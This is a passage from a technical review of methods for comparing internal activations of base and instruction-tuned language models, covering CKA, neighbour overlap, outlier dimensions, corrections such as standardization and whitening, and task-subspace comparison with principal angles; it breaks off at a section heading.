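Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used a measure that ignores most of the distances between texts. For each of $n$ texts, they took the last token's vector and found the $k = 10$ other texts with the highest cosine similarity to it. They did this in both models and counted the neighbours in common:

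$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|U_i \cap V_i\right|,$$

where $U_i$ and $V_i$ are the sets of neighbours of text $i$ in the two models. With 2,048 texts, random neighbours would give a score of about 0.005.

On web text, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar neighbours at corresponding layers throughout the network. On prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, the neighbours overlapped much less in the later layers. Wolfram and Schein suggest that instruction tuning mainly affects functions those layers perform, or that the developers trained only those layers. The result comes from one pair of models and appears only as heatmaps, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

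Large values affect nearest neighbours differently from CKA. A shared component of the same strength in all texts keeps the cosines in order, so the neighbours stay the same. If its strength varies, the texts where it is strongest become neighbours of almost everything. For two texts with ratios $R_i$ and $R_j$ and unrelated remainders, the cosine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R_i}{R_i+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{R_j}{R_j+1}}.$$

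This is largest for the texts with the largest $R_j$, whatever text $i$ is. Two models that inherit the same component would then agree on the neighbours even if their remainders had nothing in common. Counting how often each text appears as a neighbour would reveal this, because the same few texts would appear repeatedly.

Superficial features of the text can also produce agreement. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of characters, the early and late layers of different models often had the same neighbours because the strings ended in the same few characters. A base and chat pair would share this behaviour.

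Neither effect easily explains why Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version look alike on web pages but not on instructions, since the outlier dimensions should be present on both. A more likely explanation is that the model prepares its answer at the last token of an instruction, while the last token of a web page doesn't prompt it to behave like an assistant. This fits Laubrock's finding that CKA between base and post-trained models was much lower at the answer position than on the text itself. Instructions may also resemble one another more than web pages do, in which case small changes would reorder their neighbours more easily.

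The differences may be even larger on text that the chat model generates itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) grouped tokens by properties such as the entropy of the incoming token, averaged the activations in each group, and compared these averages between a base model and its instruct version by cosine similarity. On text that the instruct model had not written, the cosines were 0.07 for incoming-token entropy and 0.33 to 0.74 for the other properties. On text that the instruct model was generating, all the cosines were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38.

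Those are cosines between group averages, so they aren't comparable with a matched-token cosine of 0.96. The important result is the contrast between the two conditions. Most comparisons of base and chat models run both on text that neither wrote, but a chat model in use spends much of its time processing its own replies.

But the differences sometimes show up on web text too. *PRISM* (2026) compared base models with versions that had gone through mid-training (a training stage between pretraining and post-training) and then reinforcement learning. It used 200 prompts each from Wikipedia, general web text and a set of mathematics problems. For Granite-3.3, the largest drop in CKA was at the output layer on the mathematics problems. For LLaMA-3.1, it was on web text. The text that best reveals the differences may therefore depend on what the base model had already learned.

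### A change in behaviour that CKA can miss

Similarity scores can also stay high for reasons unrelated to outliers, even when behaviour changes a lot. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) studied unlearning (training a model to stop producing certain content) in models that take both text and images. In one experiment with LLaVA, unlearning from text alone reduced the success rate of harmful image prompts from 86% to 1%, but CKA between the original and altered models on visual inputs was still 0.95, even with the debiased estimator. In the other five combinations of model and experiment, a lower CKA went with a stronger effect of this kind.

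The paper attributes the LLaVA result to a shift in a decision boundary. CKA could miss such a shift because it subtracts the mean representation, and the study computed it separately for harmful and safe inputs, with 100 samples of each type. If unlearning added the same vector to the representation of every harmful image input, CKA would remain at one, even though the vector could move all those inputs from the side of a boundary where the model complies to the side where it refuses. Computing CKA on harmful and safe images together would reveal such a shift if it were large enough compared with the other variation.

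### The case that little changed

The near-perfect scores may still be right. Chat training is usually short compared with pretraining, so it may change the activations very little.

Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this with a small model that they trained from scratch on the same data as an existing model, 1.5-Pints, but with a different data order and different training settings. Across four layers, CKA between their model after supervised fine-tuning and the same model after DPO was 0.988 to 0.998. CKA between their DPO model and 1.5-Pints was only 0.76 to 0.79. Only the pair that shared weights had a near-perfect score, although both pairs shared training data. But models that share weights also share their large values, so the experiment does not show which part of the activations is responsible for the high score.

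Classifier transfer is better evidence, because a classifier for true and false answers has to use directions that carry that distinction. The linear classifier from layer 18 of Llama-2-7B was 80.0% accurate on the base model, 74.4% on the chat version and 76.4% on Vicuna. In the 13-billion-parameter versions, a classifier from layer 24 scored 84.1%, 82.2% and 80.7%. Most of what the classifiers relied on had therefore survived fine-tuning. But on the 7B chat model, the classifier lost almost a fifth of its margin over chance, more than one would guess from CKA scores above 0.99.

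Zhang and colleagues also tried to make a fine-tuned copy of OPT-1.3B look unrelated to the original. Adding a penalty for similar outputs to the ordinary training objective did not lower the internal similarity. Training on the penalty alone did, but the model could then only repeat words such as "and". This suggests that the similarity is tied to the model's ability to use language. The experiment doesn't show which part of the similarity matters for that ability. Massive activations are a candidate, because setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B ruins its predictions.

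*PRISM* also found little sign of further change after mid-training. The CKA curves between the base model and the version with reinforcement learning were nearly identical to those between the base model and the mid-trained version. The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning adds no representational shift. The study averaged each text's activations over all tokens, so differences in text length could have inflated CKA enough to hide a modest shift.

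A few thousand fine-tuning examples may well leave most activations almost unchanged. It is harder to believe that 700 billion tokens of training did so in Llemma, although training on mathematics might not much affect how a model represents questions about popular misconceptions. If the similarity is real in these cases, the scores should stay close to one after the large values are removed.

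## Removing or rescaling the large values, and what is lost

If a few large values produce most of a similarity score, the natural check is to remove or shrink them and recompute the score. Corrections range from leaving out one or two tokens to discarding all magnitudes. They change only the recorded activations, not how the model runs. But each correction can also remove real differences that fine-tuning produced.

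### Dropping sink tokens

The mildest correction is to leave the sink tokens' vectors out of the comparison. This matters most for pooled vectors and for CKA computed over tokens. In the earlier pooling example, removing the sink token lowers the cosine from 0.99 to about zero. Dropping the sinks is also more reliable than using debiased CKA, which can remove the influence of one sink token but not of two.

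The simplest rule is to drop the first token, but this misses the massive activations at the first period or newline in LLaMA2-7B and at words such as "and" in Mixtral. A more thorough rule is to drop every token that has a massive activation in either model. Both models need checking because fine-tuning can create new sinks, which lower CKA.

However, new sinks are a real effect of fine-tuning, and dropping them hides it. They may include the position from which the chat model answers. A study that drops sink tokens should report how many it dropped in each model and at which positions.

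Dropping tokens does nothing about outlier dimensions.

### Subtracting the mean

The next correction subtracts the average vector $\mu$ of a corpus from every token's vector:

$$x' = x - \mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t.$$

Subtracting the mean activation from each model's activations removes a long mean vector and any outlier dimension that is nearly constant. CKA already includes this step, so it only changes cosine similarities.

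An invented pair of models shows how far it goes. Each vector has 1,002 coordinates:

- Coordinate A is about 100 on every token, with a standard deviation of 1.
- Coordinate B is +50 on half of the tokens and −50 on the rest.
- The other 1,000 coordinates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Coordinates A and B have the same values in both models, while each of the other coordinates has a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The matched-token cosine is 0.96, and linear CKA is 0.9999 with enough inputs. Subtracting the mean removes almost all of A but leaves B, which has a mean of zero, unchanged, so the cosine only falls to 0.86.

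Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean made cosine similarities between words match human ratings better in most models. It did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates with very high variance still determined which words looked similar.

The effect of subtracting a mean also depends on which corpus the mean comes from. If a researcher computes the mean on Wikipedia and subtracts it from dialogue vectors, every vector still contains a shared component, equal to the difference between the dialogue mean and the Wikipedia mean. A cosine similarity well above zero between mismatched tokens after the subtraction would reveal this component.

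A corpus that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. If all the texts are harmful requests, their mean activation includes whatever the model represents about harmful requests in general, and subtracting the mean removes that information from the comparison.

### Standardization

Standardization subtracts the mean and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over the corpus:

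$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Every coordinate then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an outlier dimension counts no more than any other coordinate. In the invented pair, the cosine falls to 0.50 and CKA to 0.25, almost exactly what the 1,000 ordinary coordinates give on their own. (The CKA score is lower because CKA squares the correlations.)

Standardization works less well on massive activations. If a coordinate is near zero on all but one of $n$ tokens, its standardized value on that one token is about $\sqrt{n}$ (64 in a sample of 4,096 tokens), however large the original value was. Two such coordinates would still make up about two thirds of the sink token's squared length. The massive activation also inflates the standard deviation, so dividing by it almost erases the coordinate on every other token. Dropping the sink tokens before computing the mean and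 standard deviation avoids both problems.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardization worked best of the corrections they tried. They compared the similarities between word vectors with four sets of human similarity ratings, covering 4,577 word pairs, and averaged each word's vector over at least 200 sentences. Standardization improved the match with the ratings in every layer of GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, and in all but the early layers of BERT.

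Earlier work had found that similarities in the final layers hardly matched human ratings, and some researchers concluded that these layers had become specialized for the training task. Standardization overturned that conclusion, because after it the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones. Standardization could similarly change a plot that shows a base and chat model diverging at certain layers.

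Standardization can also affect the same model in very different ways. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) compares each sentence containing a noun compound, such as "eager beaver", with the same sentence containing a synonym, such as "hardworking person". The researchers then standardized the vectors and checked whether the similarities kept their order.

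For LLaMA2, the rank correlation between the similarities before and after the correction was 0.93 to 0.96 on three of the four sets of sentences. It was only 0.65 on English sentences with an uninformative context, so the correction changed the ranking considerably there.

These correlations do not show which order is better or how far the average similarity fell. It is also unclear how many coordinates caused the reordering, because the article's main text mentions standardizing the three most dominant coordinates, while the appendix describes standardizing all of them.

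### Whose mean and standard deviation to use

Both studies compared vectors within a single model. A researcher comparing two models also has to decide which model's mean and standard deviation to use.

Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the base model, and fine-tuning adds 1, or two standard deviations, to it on every token. A token with a value of 5.3 in the base model then has a value of 6.3 in the chat model.

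- **Each model's own statistics:** The chat model's mean is 6, so both values are 0.6 standard deviations above their model's mean. The shift has disappeared.
- **The base model's statistics for both:** The values are 0.6 and 2.6, and the shift of two standard deviations is still there.

The difference affects whether a probe for the base model can be reused on the chat model. If the values are normally distributed, a probe that splits the base model's tokens in half at the mean would put about 98% of the chat model's tokens on one side.

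A shift in one coordinate out of 4,096 barely changes the cosine, which would be 0.9995 even with the base model's statistics. But if every coordinate shifts by two standard deviations, some up and some down, the same activations can give very different scores. In the table, $z$ is a token's standardized value in the base model, for a coordinate that shifts up.

| Statistics used | Base value | Chat value | Typical cosine |
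|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own | $z$ | $z$ | 1 |
| The base model's for both | $z$ | $z+2$ | 0.45 |
| Pooled over both models | $(z-1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(z+1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 |

The pooled mean lies halfway between the two models' means, so subtracting it puts them on opposite sides of zero. This is why the pooled score is the lowest.

Each model's own statistics, which Laubrock used, are suitable for testing whether the two models distinguish tokens in the same way. The base model's statistics are better for testing whether a tool built on the base model will work on the chat model, because the tool was built for that mean and scale. Fine-tuning can shift activations by a constant, at least when it is narrow.

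CKA centers each dimension, which removes any constant shift, so only the choice of standard deviation affects the result. If fine-tuning doubled the standard deviation of an outlier dimension, dividing by each model's own standard deviation would hide the change. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on classification tasks did increase the variance of its outlier dimensions, and also lowered their mean.

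Scaling the chat model's activations by the base model's standard deviations can create new outlier dimensions. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, dividing by 0.01 gives it a standard deviation of 100 in the chat model. Listing the coordinates whose standard deviations differ most between the two models would reveal such cases.

### Using the model's own gains

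Before comparing vectors, a researcher can rescale their coordinates the same way the model does when it normalizes the residual stream. This weights each coordinate by how strongly the next block receives it, and it doesn't require a corpus.

Evidence for this approach comes from image models. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a family of image encoders and describes outlier dimensions in them that grow with depth and during training. The final normalization layer learns to scale these dimensions down substantially, so the paper recommends applying it to the final features. Its learned gains may not suit the values in earlier layers, so for those the paper uses batch normalization, which standardizes each coordinate over a batch of inputs.

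The effect of normalizing features depends on the task. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) compared the features of several image models before and after the final normalization. Normalization had a large effect on dividing images into meaningful regions without labels, especially for DINOv3, but only a modest effect on matching corresponding parts of different images.

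Each block in a language model has its own normalization gains, so these can be used instead of the final layer's. But RMSNorm does not subtract a mean, so a constant outlier dimension with an ordinary gain would still dominate the cosine similarity. Massive activations also remain large after normalization, which is how they produce attention sinks. Later blocks apply different gains to the same residual stream, so the corrected score describes the input to only one block.

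### Deleting coordinates

Deleting the outlier dimensions removes their terms from the cosine or their columns from the CKA matrices. In the invented pair, deleting A and B gives a cosine of 0.50 and a CKA score of 0.25, about the same as standardization. But deletion discards all the information in those dimensions, which standardization keeps at an ordinary weight.

It is hard to decide which coordinates to delete. Rudman and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. This rule would find B but miss A, which is large but nearly constant. Macocco and colleagues' rule, based on a coordinate's median value, would find both. But it would miss a coordinate whose only large values are massive activations, since those barely change the median.

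Deleting too few coordinates can leave most of the inflation in place. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates contribute almost equally to the average cosine, so if only one were deleted, the other two would still dominate it. But Rudman and colleagues found 64 different outlier dimensions in RoBERTa across their tasks and training runs, and deleting them all would discard a twelfth of the vector.

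Each layer also needs its own list of outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues found that most of the outlier dimensions in the last layer were not outliers in earlier ones. Within a layer, the researcher has to delete the same coordinates from both models. Combining the two models' lists would also include any coordinate that became an outlier only during fine-tuning.

Deleting outlier dimensions doesn't help when the large component is a long mean vector in which no single coordinate stands out. In that case, only subtracting the mean helps.

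### Removing the top principal components

*All-but-the-top*, a method that Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 for word vectors, subtracts the mean and then removes the $D$ directions of greatest variance:

$$x' = (x-\mu) - \sum_{k=1}^{D}\left(u_k\cdot(x-\mu)\right)u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the $k$-th principal component, as a vector of length 1. This handles a large varying component whether it lies along one coordinate or is spread over many. In the invented pair, removing a single component eliminates B and gives nearly the same scores as deleting both A and B.

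Mu and Viswanath suggest setting $D$, the number of components removed, to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, which would be 7 for GPT-2 and 41 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. The result can depend heavily on $D$. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing seven components generally helped, but the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. Removing only one component worked better in RoBERTa, but no value of $D$ significantly improved the final layer of GPT-2.

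Anyone comparing two models must again choose whose components to remove. Computing the components from the two models' pooled activations is especially risky. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and fine-tuning shifts each of 4,096 standardized coordinates by two standard deviations, the pooled variance is about 4,097 along the direction of the shift and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The top component is then the difference between the models, and removing it deletes the entire effect of fine-tuning.

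Removing each model's own top components can also hide a change. If fine-tuning turned a minor direction into one of the chat model's largest, all-but-the-top would remove it from the chat model. Removing the base model's top components from both models avoids this, but it leaves in place any new large component, which the researcher can then examine separately.

### Whitening

Standardization gives every coordinate a variance of 1. *Whitening* does the same for every direction, and it also removes the correlations between coordinates. If the covariance matrix of the activations is $U\Lambda U^{\top}$, with the principal components in the columns of $U$ and their variances on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, the whitened vector is

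$$x' = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

Whitening shrinks the directions that vary most, so no direction can dominate, even a large one that is spread over many coordinates. But it also enlarges directions that hardly vary.

Suppose two models share 10 directions with a variance of 100, which hold everything of interest. In another 990 directions, each model has unrelated noise with a variance of only 0.01. Before whitening, the shared directions contribute 1,000 to the average squared length of a centered vector and the noise contributes 9.9, so the cosine is

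$$\frac{1000}{1000+9.9} \approx 0.99.$$

After whitening, every direction contributes 1, and the cosine is $10/1000 = 0.01$. Two models that agree on 99% of their variance now look unrelated. CKA falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.01 for the same reason.

Standardization could do the same damage if each of the 10 shared directions lay along a single coordinate. If the directions were spread evenly over all the coordinates, each coordinate would already have a variance of about 1, and standardization would change almost nothing.

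A common remedy is to add a constant $\varepsilon$ to every variance before dividing, which limits how much whitening can enlarge a low-variance direction. The score then depends on $\varepsilon$. In this example, the cosine is about 0.50 with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.90 with $\varepsilon = 10$.

Whitening can also produce false agreement. If there are no more inputs than independent dimensions, whitening a model's activations on those inputs makes every input equally distant from every other. The table of similarities between inputs then has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, so CKA is exactly 1 for any two models. A comparison on 200 texts with 4,096 dimensions would meet this condition. This is a case of the theorem by Kornblith and colleagues about scores with too many invariances.

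### Rank correlation

The remaining corrections discard magnitudes and keep only an order. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each of a vector's $d$ values by its rank within the vector and then computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of coordinate $i$. This formula assumes that no two values in a vector are equal.

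In rank correlation, a coordinate that is the largest in both vectors contributes only about $3/d$ to the score, or 0.0007 for 4,096 dimensions, whether its value is 10 or 10,000. Rank correlation therefore limits the effect of both outlier dimensions and massive activations, and it requires no corpus or threshold. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, it improved the match with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization or all-but-the-top did.

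Rank correlation does not remove the effect of a long mean vector, because coordinates with high means tend to rank high on every token. If the means vary across coordinates as much as each coordinate varies across tokens, two unrelated tokens have a rank correlation of about 0.48. Subtracting the mean first solves this, but the result then depends on the corpus used to compute the mean.

Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Most coordinates in a typical vector are close to zero, where a tiny change can move a value past hundreds of others.

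### Nearest neighbours and triplets

Nearest-neighbour overlap ranks inputs instead of coordinates, considering only which texts or tokens are closest to each other. Soares and colleagues found that it fell almost to zero in the outlier test described earlier, as CKA did, although one might expect it to withstand a few extreme inputs.

They attribute this to finding neighbours by inner product. A very long vector has large inner products with many others, so it becomes a neighbour of all of them. Euclidean distance avoids this failure because a very long vector is far from ordinary ones.

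The overlap also depends on the number of neighbours. If the points form separate clusters and each point's neighbours are the rest of its cluster, the overlap is 1 even when points swap positions within a cluster or an entire cluster moves to a different part of the space.

Soares and colleagues propose a *triplet index* instead. It is the share of input triplets $(i, j, k)$ for which the same one of $j$ and $k$ is closer to $i$ in both models, so it is about 0.5 for unrelated representations. If 2% of the inputs change arbitrarily, about 94% of the triplets contain none of them ($0.98^3$), so the index can change by at most about 0.06.

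This protects against sink tokens but not against outlier dimensions. Suppose the two models are unrelated except that both have a coordinate like B, which swings between large positive and negative values. In half of all triplets, $j$ and $k$ have opposite signs on that coordinate, which decides the comparison the same way in both models. The models agree on half of the other triplets by chance, so the score is 0.75. Standardizing the activations first would lower the score to about 0.5.

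### Whether the large values are noise

All of these corrections assume that the large values deserve less weight than they have in the uncorrected score. Timkey and van Schijndel found support for this assumption when they set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers of their models and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not have a matching influence on the predictions, and in GPT-2 and XLNet removing them had almost no effect. Outlier dimensions in general, however, often mattered more than ordinary coordinates.

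Later experiments found larger effects. Macocco and colleagues set all the outlier dimensions in the last layer to zero at once and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly in 50,000 Wikipedia extracts.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Normal accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
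| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions make common words more likely. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia 12B, the model predicted "the" in 15,272 of the 50,000 cases, more often than any other token. When they removed only those 36, the model predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504.

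The outlier dimensions push the model towards predicting common words in nearly every context, and the other coordinates have to outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. Chat training could plausibly change this effect, since conversational replies use different words from web text. Any correction that removes the mean could hide such a change.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator* (Li, 2026) removes the extreme values from three coordinates that carry massive activations by fixing them at zero or at their median values throughout the network. The table gives the prediction loss, where lower is better.

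| Model | Normal loss | Loss with three coordinates fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia 410M | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Fixing three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. The result for Llama 3 8B is worse than the loss of about 11.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The test used only eight sequences, but effects this large are unlikely to be due to the choice of sequences.

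Differences in method may explain part of the conflict with the 2021 result. Timkey and van Schijndel removed each coordinate by setting its normalization parameters to zero. In GPT-2, the coordinate then no longer reaches the next step, but its large value still affects the normalization scale. Li changed the residual stream itself, so every other coordinate became larger after normalization. The later studies also removed several coordinates at once. Macocco and colleagues' results for Gemma and OPT show that the effect also depends on the model.

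A value can be essential to a model without carrying any information about the text. If a coordinate is 1,000 on the first token of every text, removing it may ruin the predictions, even though the coordinate does not help distinguish one text from another. Experiments that set coordinates to zero cannot show whether the model needs a coordinate's constant part or its variation. Fixing each outlier dimension at its own average would be a better test, because it would remove only the variation.

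### Task information in outlier dimensions

Rudman and colleagues give more direct evidence that the variation can matter. They fine-tuned eight small models on five classification tasks, then tried to classify the examples using only the coordinate with the highest variance and a single threshold. The table shows accuracy on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

| Model | Full model | One coordinate |
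|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| ALBERT | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| GPT-2 | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| BERT | 90.1% | 69.7% |
| DistilBERT | 86.5% | 66.1% |
| Pythia 70M | 80.1% | 62.9% |
| RoBERTa | 92.8% | 59.7% |

In four of the eight models, a single coordinate nearly matched the full model's accuracy. Coordinates with more variance generally did better on their own. BERT's highest-variance coordinate was an exception and did poorly, but the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance came within 1% of the full model's accuracy.

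The results also varied by task. On RTE, another test of whether one text follows from another, Pythia 410M scored 71.9% with all its coordinates but 47.7% with only one, which is no better than guessing.

Training a model to give one of two labels may push the label into coordinates that already vary a lot, so the outlier dimensions may not have held the answers before fine-tuning. Corrections that delete those coordinates would then remove what fine-tuning added. It is unknown whether chat training also puts what it adds into such coordinates. The models in the study had at most 410 million parameters, and a chat model has to do much more than choose between two labels.

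Most of the outlier dimensions remained after fine-tuning. In GPT-2, the three largest before fine-tuning were still the three largest afterwards. A high uncorrected similarity score could therefore reflect a coordinate that both models use but whose function fine-tuning has partly changed.

### Reporting scores with and without correction

The large values may be a constant the model needs, a preference for common words, or the answer to a task, so neither the corrected nor the uncorrected similarity score is the true one. Studies of base and chat models should report both scores for the same tokens and layers.

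It would be useful to report at least the uncorrected score, the score without sink tokens, and two standardized scores, one using each model's own statistics and one using the base model's statistics for both. The differences between these scores help locate a change.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High before and after standardization | The models also agree on most ordinary coordinates |
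| High before, low after | The agreement is mainly in the large values, or standardization has amplified noise |
| Low before, high without sink tokens | Fine-tuning created or removed sinks |
| High with each model's own statistics, low with the base model's | Fine-tuning shifted or rescaled many coordinates |

The second pattern is ambiguous. As a control, a researcher could apply the same correction to two late checkpoints from the base model's pretraining. If their similarity score drops as much as the score between the base and chat models, the drop is not specific to chat training.

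## Comparing only the directions that carry a task

The corrections in the previous section all weight directions by their size or variance. But someone who wants to reuse a truth probe on a chat model cares only about the one or few directions that distinguish true from false, whatever their size. The directions that carry a distinction like this form a *task subspace*. We can use labelled examples to find this subspace in each model, then compare the models only within it.

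### Finding the directions

For a distinction between two classes, the simplest choice is the difference between the class means:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}.$$

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, build steering vectors this way from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, one of which matches the behaviour of interest. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the two letters.

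A distinction with many classes usually needs several directions. A linear probe for 30 classes has 30 weight vectors, and a singular value decomposition (SVD) of their matrix gives perpendicular directions in order of importance. The first $k$ directions become the columns of a matrix $U$, and $z = U^{\top}x$ reduces each activation vector $x$ to $k$ numbers.

Another option is to apply the SVD to the differences between paired prompts, as Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) do in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. They subtract the mean difference first, so their subspaces describe how the contrast varies from pair to pair. Skipping that step lets the subspace include the difference between the class means.

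The models need to be compared on different texts from those used to find the directions. With 200 labelled texts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can normally fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. A probe fitted to each model could therefore score every text in one class +1 and every text in the other −1. The two models' scores would then agree exactly on those texts, even if neither probe had found a direction that carries the task. Related texts, such as the turns of one conversation, should all go in the same set.

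### Why a difference of means corrects itself

Suppose each activation vector is the sum of a constant $c$, a part that depends on the class and a part that varies between individual texts. Both class means contain $c$, so it cancels in their difference, $v$. A constant outlier dimension therefore contributes nothing to $v$, however large it is. The subtraction requires no reference corpus or list of outlier dimensions. The constant can differ between the two models because it cancels within each.

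Paired prompts cancel more. Whatever the activations represent about the question alone is the same for both answers, so it disappears from each difference.

A large value does not cancel if it occurs more often in one class. Suppose a researcher uses the last token of each statement in LLaMA2-7B, and this token is sometimes a period with a massive activation of about 2,600. If this is one percentage point more common among true statements than among false ones, the class means differ by 26 at that coordinate, twice the length of an ordinary token's entire vector. The difference vector would mostly point along that coordinate in both the base and the chat model, so the cosine between the two difference vectors would be close to one.

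Less extreme confounds have the same effect. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the answer letter is A or B. If A were always the answer that matched the behaviour, the steering vector would include the difference between the letters, and a base and chat model would probably have that difference in common.

Random variation can also survive the subtraction. If an outlier dimension has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and is unrelated to the classes, the means of $n$ examples per class still differ by about $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ by chance. With $\sigma = 50$ and 100 examples per class, that is about 7. If the real difference between the classes has a length of 2, the estimated direction is mostly noise. Two models that share the outlier dimension and run on the same texts will share this noise, so their directions will look alike. If the cosine stays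 high when the comparison is repeated with shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for both models, shared noise can explain the similarity.

Dividing each vector by its length before averaging also prevents the constant from cancelling if the typical length differs between the classes, because the division leaves the constant larger in short vectors than in long ones.

### Principal angles

If each model has one task direction, the cosine between the two directions is enough. For subspaces with $k$ dimensions, the equivalent is a set of $k$ *principal angles*. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the base and chat subspaces. The usual method, which *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) credits to Björck and Golub, takes the SVD

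$$U^{\top}V = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_k)\,Q^{\top}.$$

The first angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle that remains among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The average squared cosine summarizes them in one number:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(U,V) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2.$$

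The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. If they have different numbers of dimensions, the number of angles equals the dimension of the smaller subspace, so the average cosine is 1 whenever the larger subspace contains the smaller, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes.

Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $k/d$ (*Keep It CALM*, 2026), because each captures, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of any vector's squared length. With 10 directions out of 4,096, the expected overlap is 0.0024. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measured an average angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream with roughly 4,000 dimensions.

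Random subspaces are an easy baseline to beat. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) extracted four-dimensional subspaces from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separate a reckless persona from a careful one, with one subspace for each of four subject areas. The average overlap between areas was 0.513, 657 times the random value of 4/5,120. But subspaces for a difference in style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more between areas, at 0.801. The combined persona and style subspaces represent different distinctions, yet they overlapped at 0.182, more than 100 times the random value for their size.

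A stricter baseline for a base and chat pair would be the overlap between the base model's subspace for one task and the chat model's subspace for another. If that overlap is nearly as high as the overlap for the same task, the subspaces probably share something unrelated to the task. Sharma and colleagues found this within single models, where subspaces for different kinds of refusal looked very similar until the team removed two directions that tracked the overall decision to refuse or comply. The overlaps then ranged from low to high.

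### How well a model agrees with itself

Two models can have the same task direction and still score low if the examples are too few to estimate it well. To check this, a researcher can split the labelled examples into two halves, estimate the direction from each half in the same model, and take the cosine between the two estimates. If each estimate is the true direction $v$ plus independent noise $e$, this *split-half* cosine is approximately

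$$r = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

The noise lowers the cosine between the two models in the same way. Dividing by the square root of the two split-half values gives an estimate of the cosine without noise:

$$\cos(v_{\text{base}}, v_{\text{chat}}) \approx \frac{\cos(\hat v_{\text{base}}, \hat v_{\text{chat}})}{\sqrt{r_{\text{base}}\,r_{\text{chat}}}}.$$

For example, if the measured cosine is 0.6 and the split-half values are 0.8 for the base model and 0.9 for the chat model, the corrected cosine is about 0.71. If the base model's split-half value were 0.3 instead, identical directions would have a measured cosine of about 0.52.

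The base model's direction should come from one half of the examples and the chat model's from the other. Otherwise, noise from a shared outlier dimension counts as agreement between the models. But a high split-half similarity does not rule out a confound such as the answer letter, because both halves share it. As a related check, Sharma and colleagues resampled their examples and found that their subspaces were stable and overlapped far more than random ones.

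### CKA inside the subspace and probe transfer

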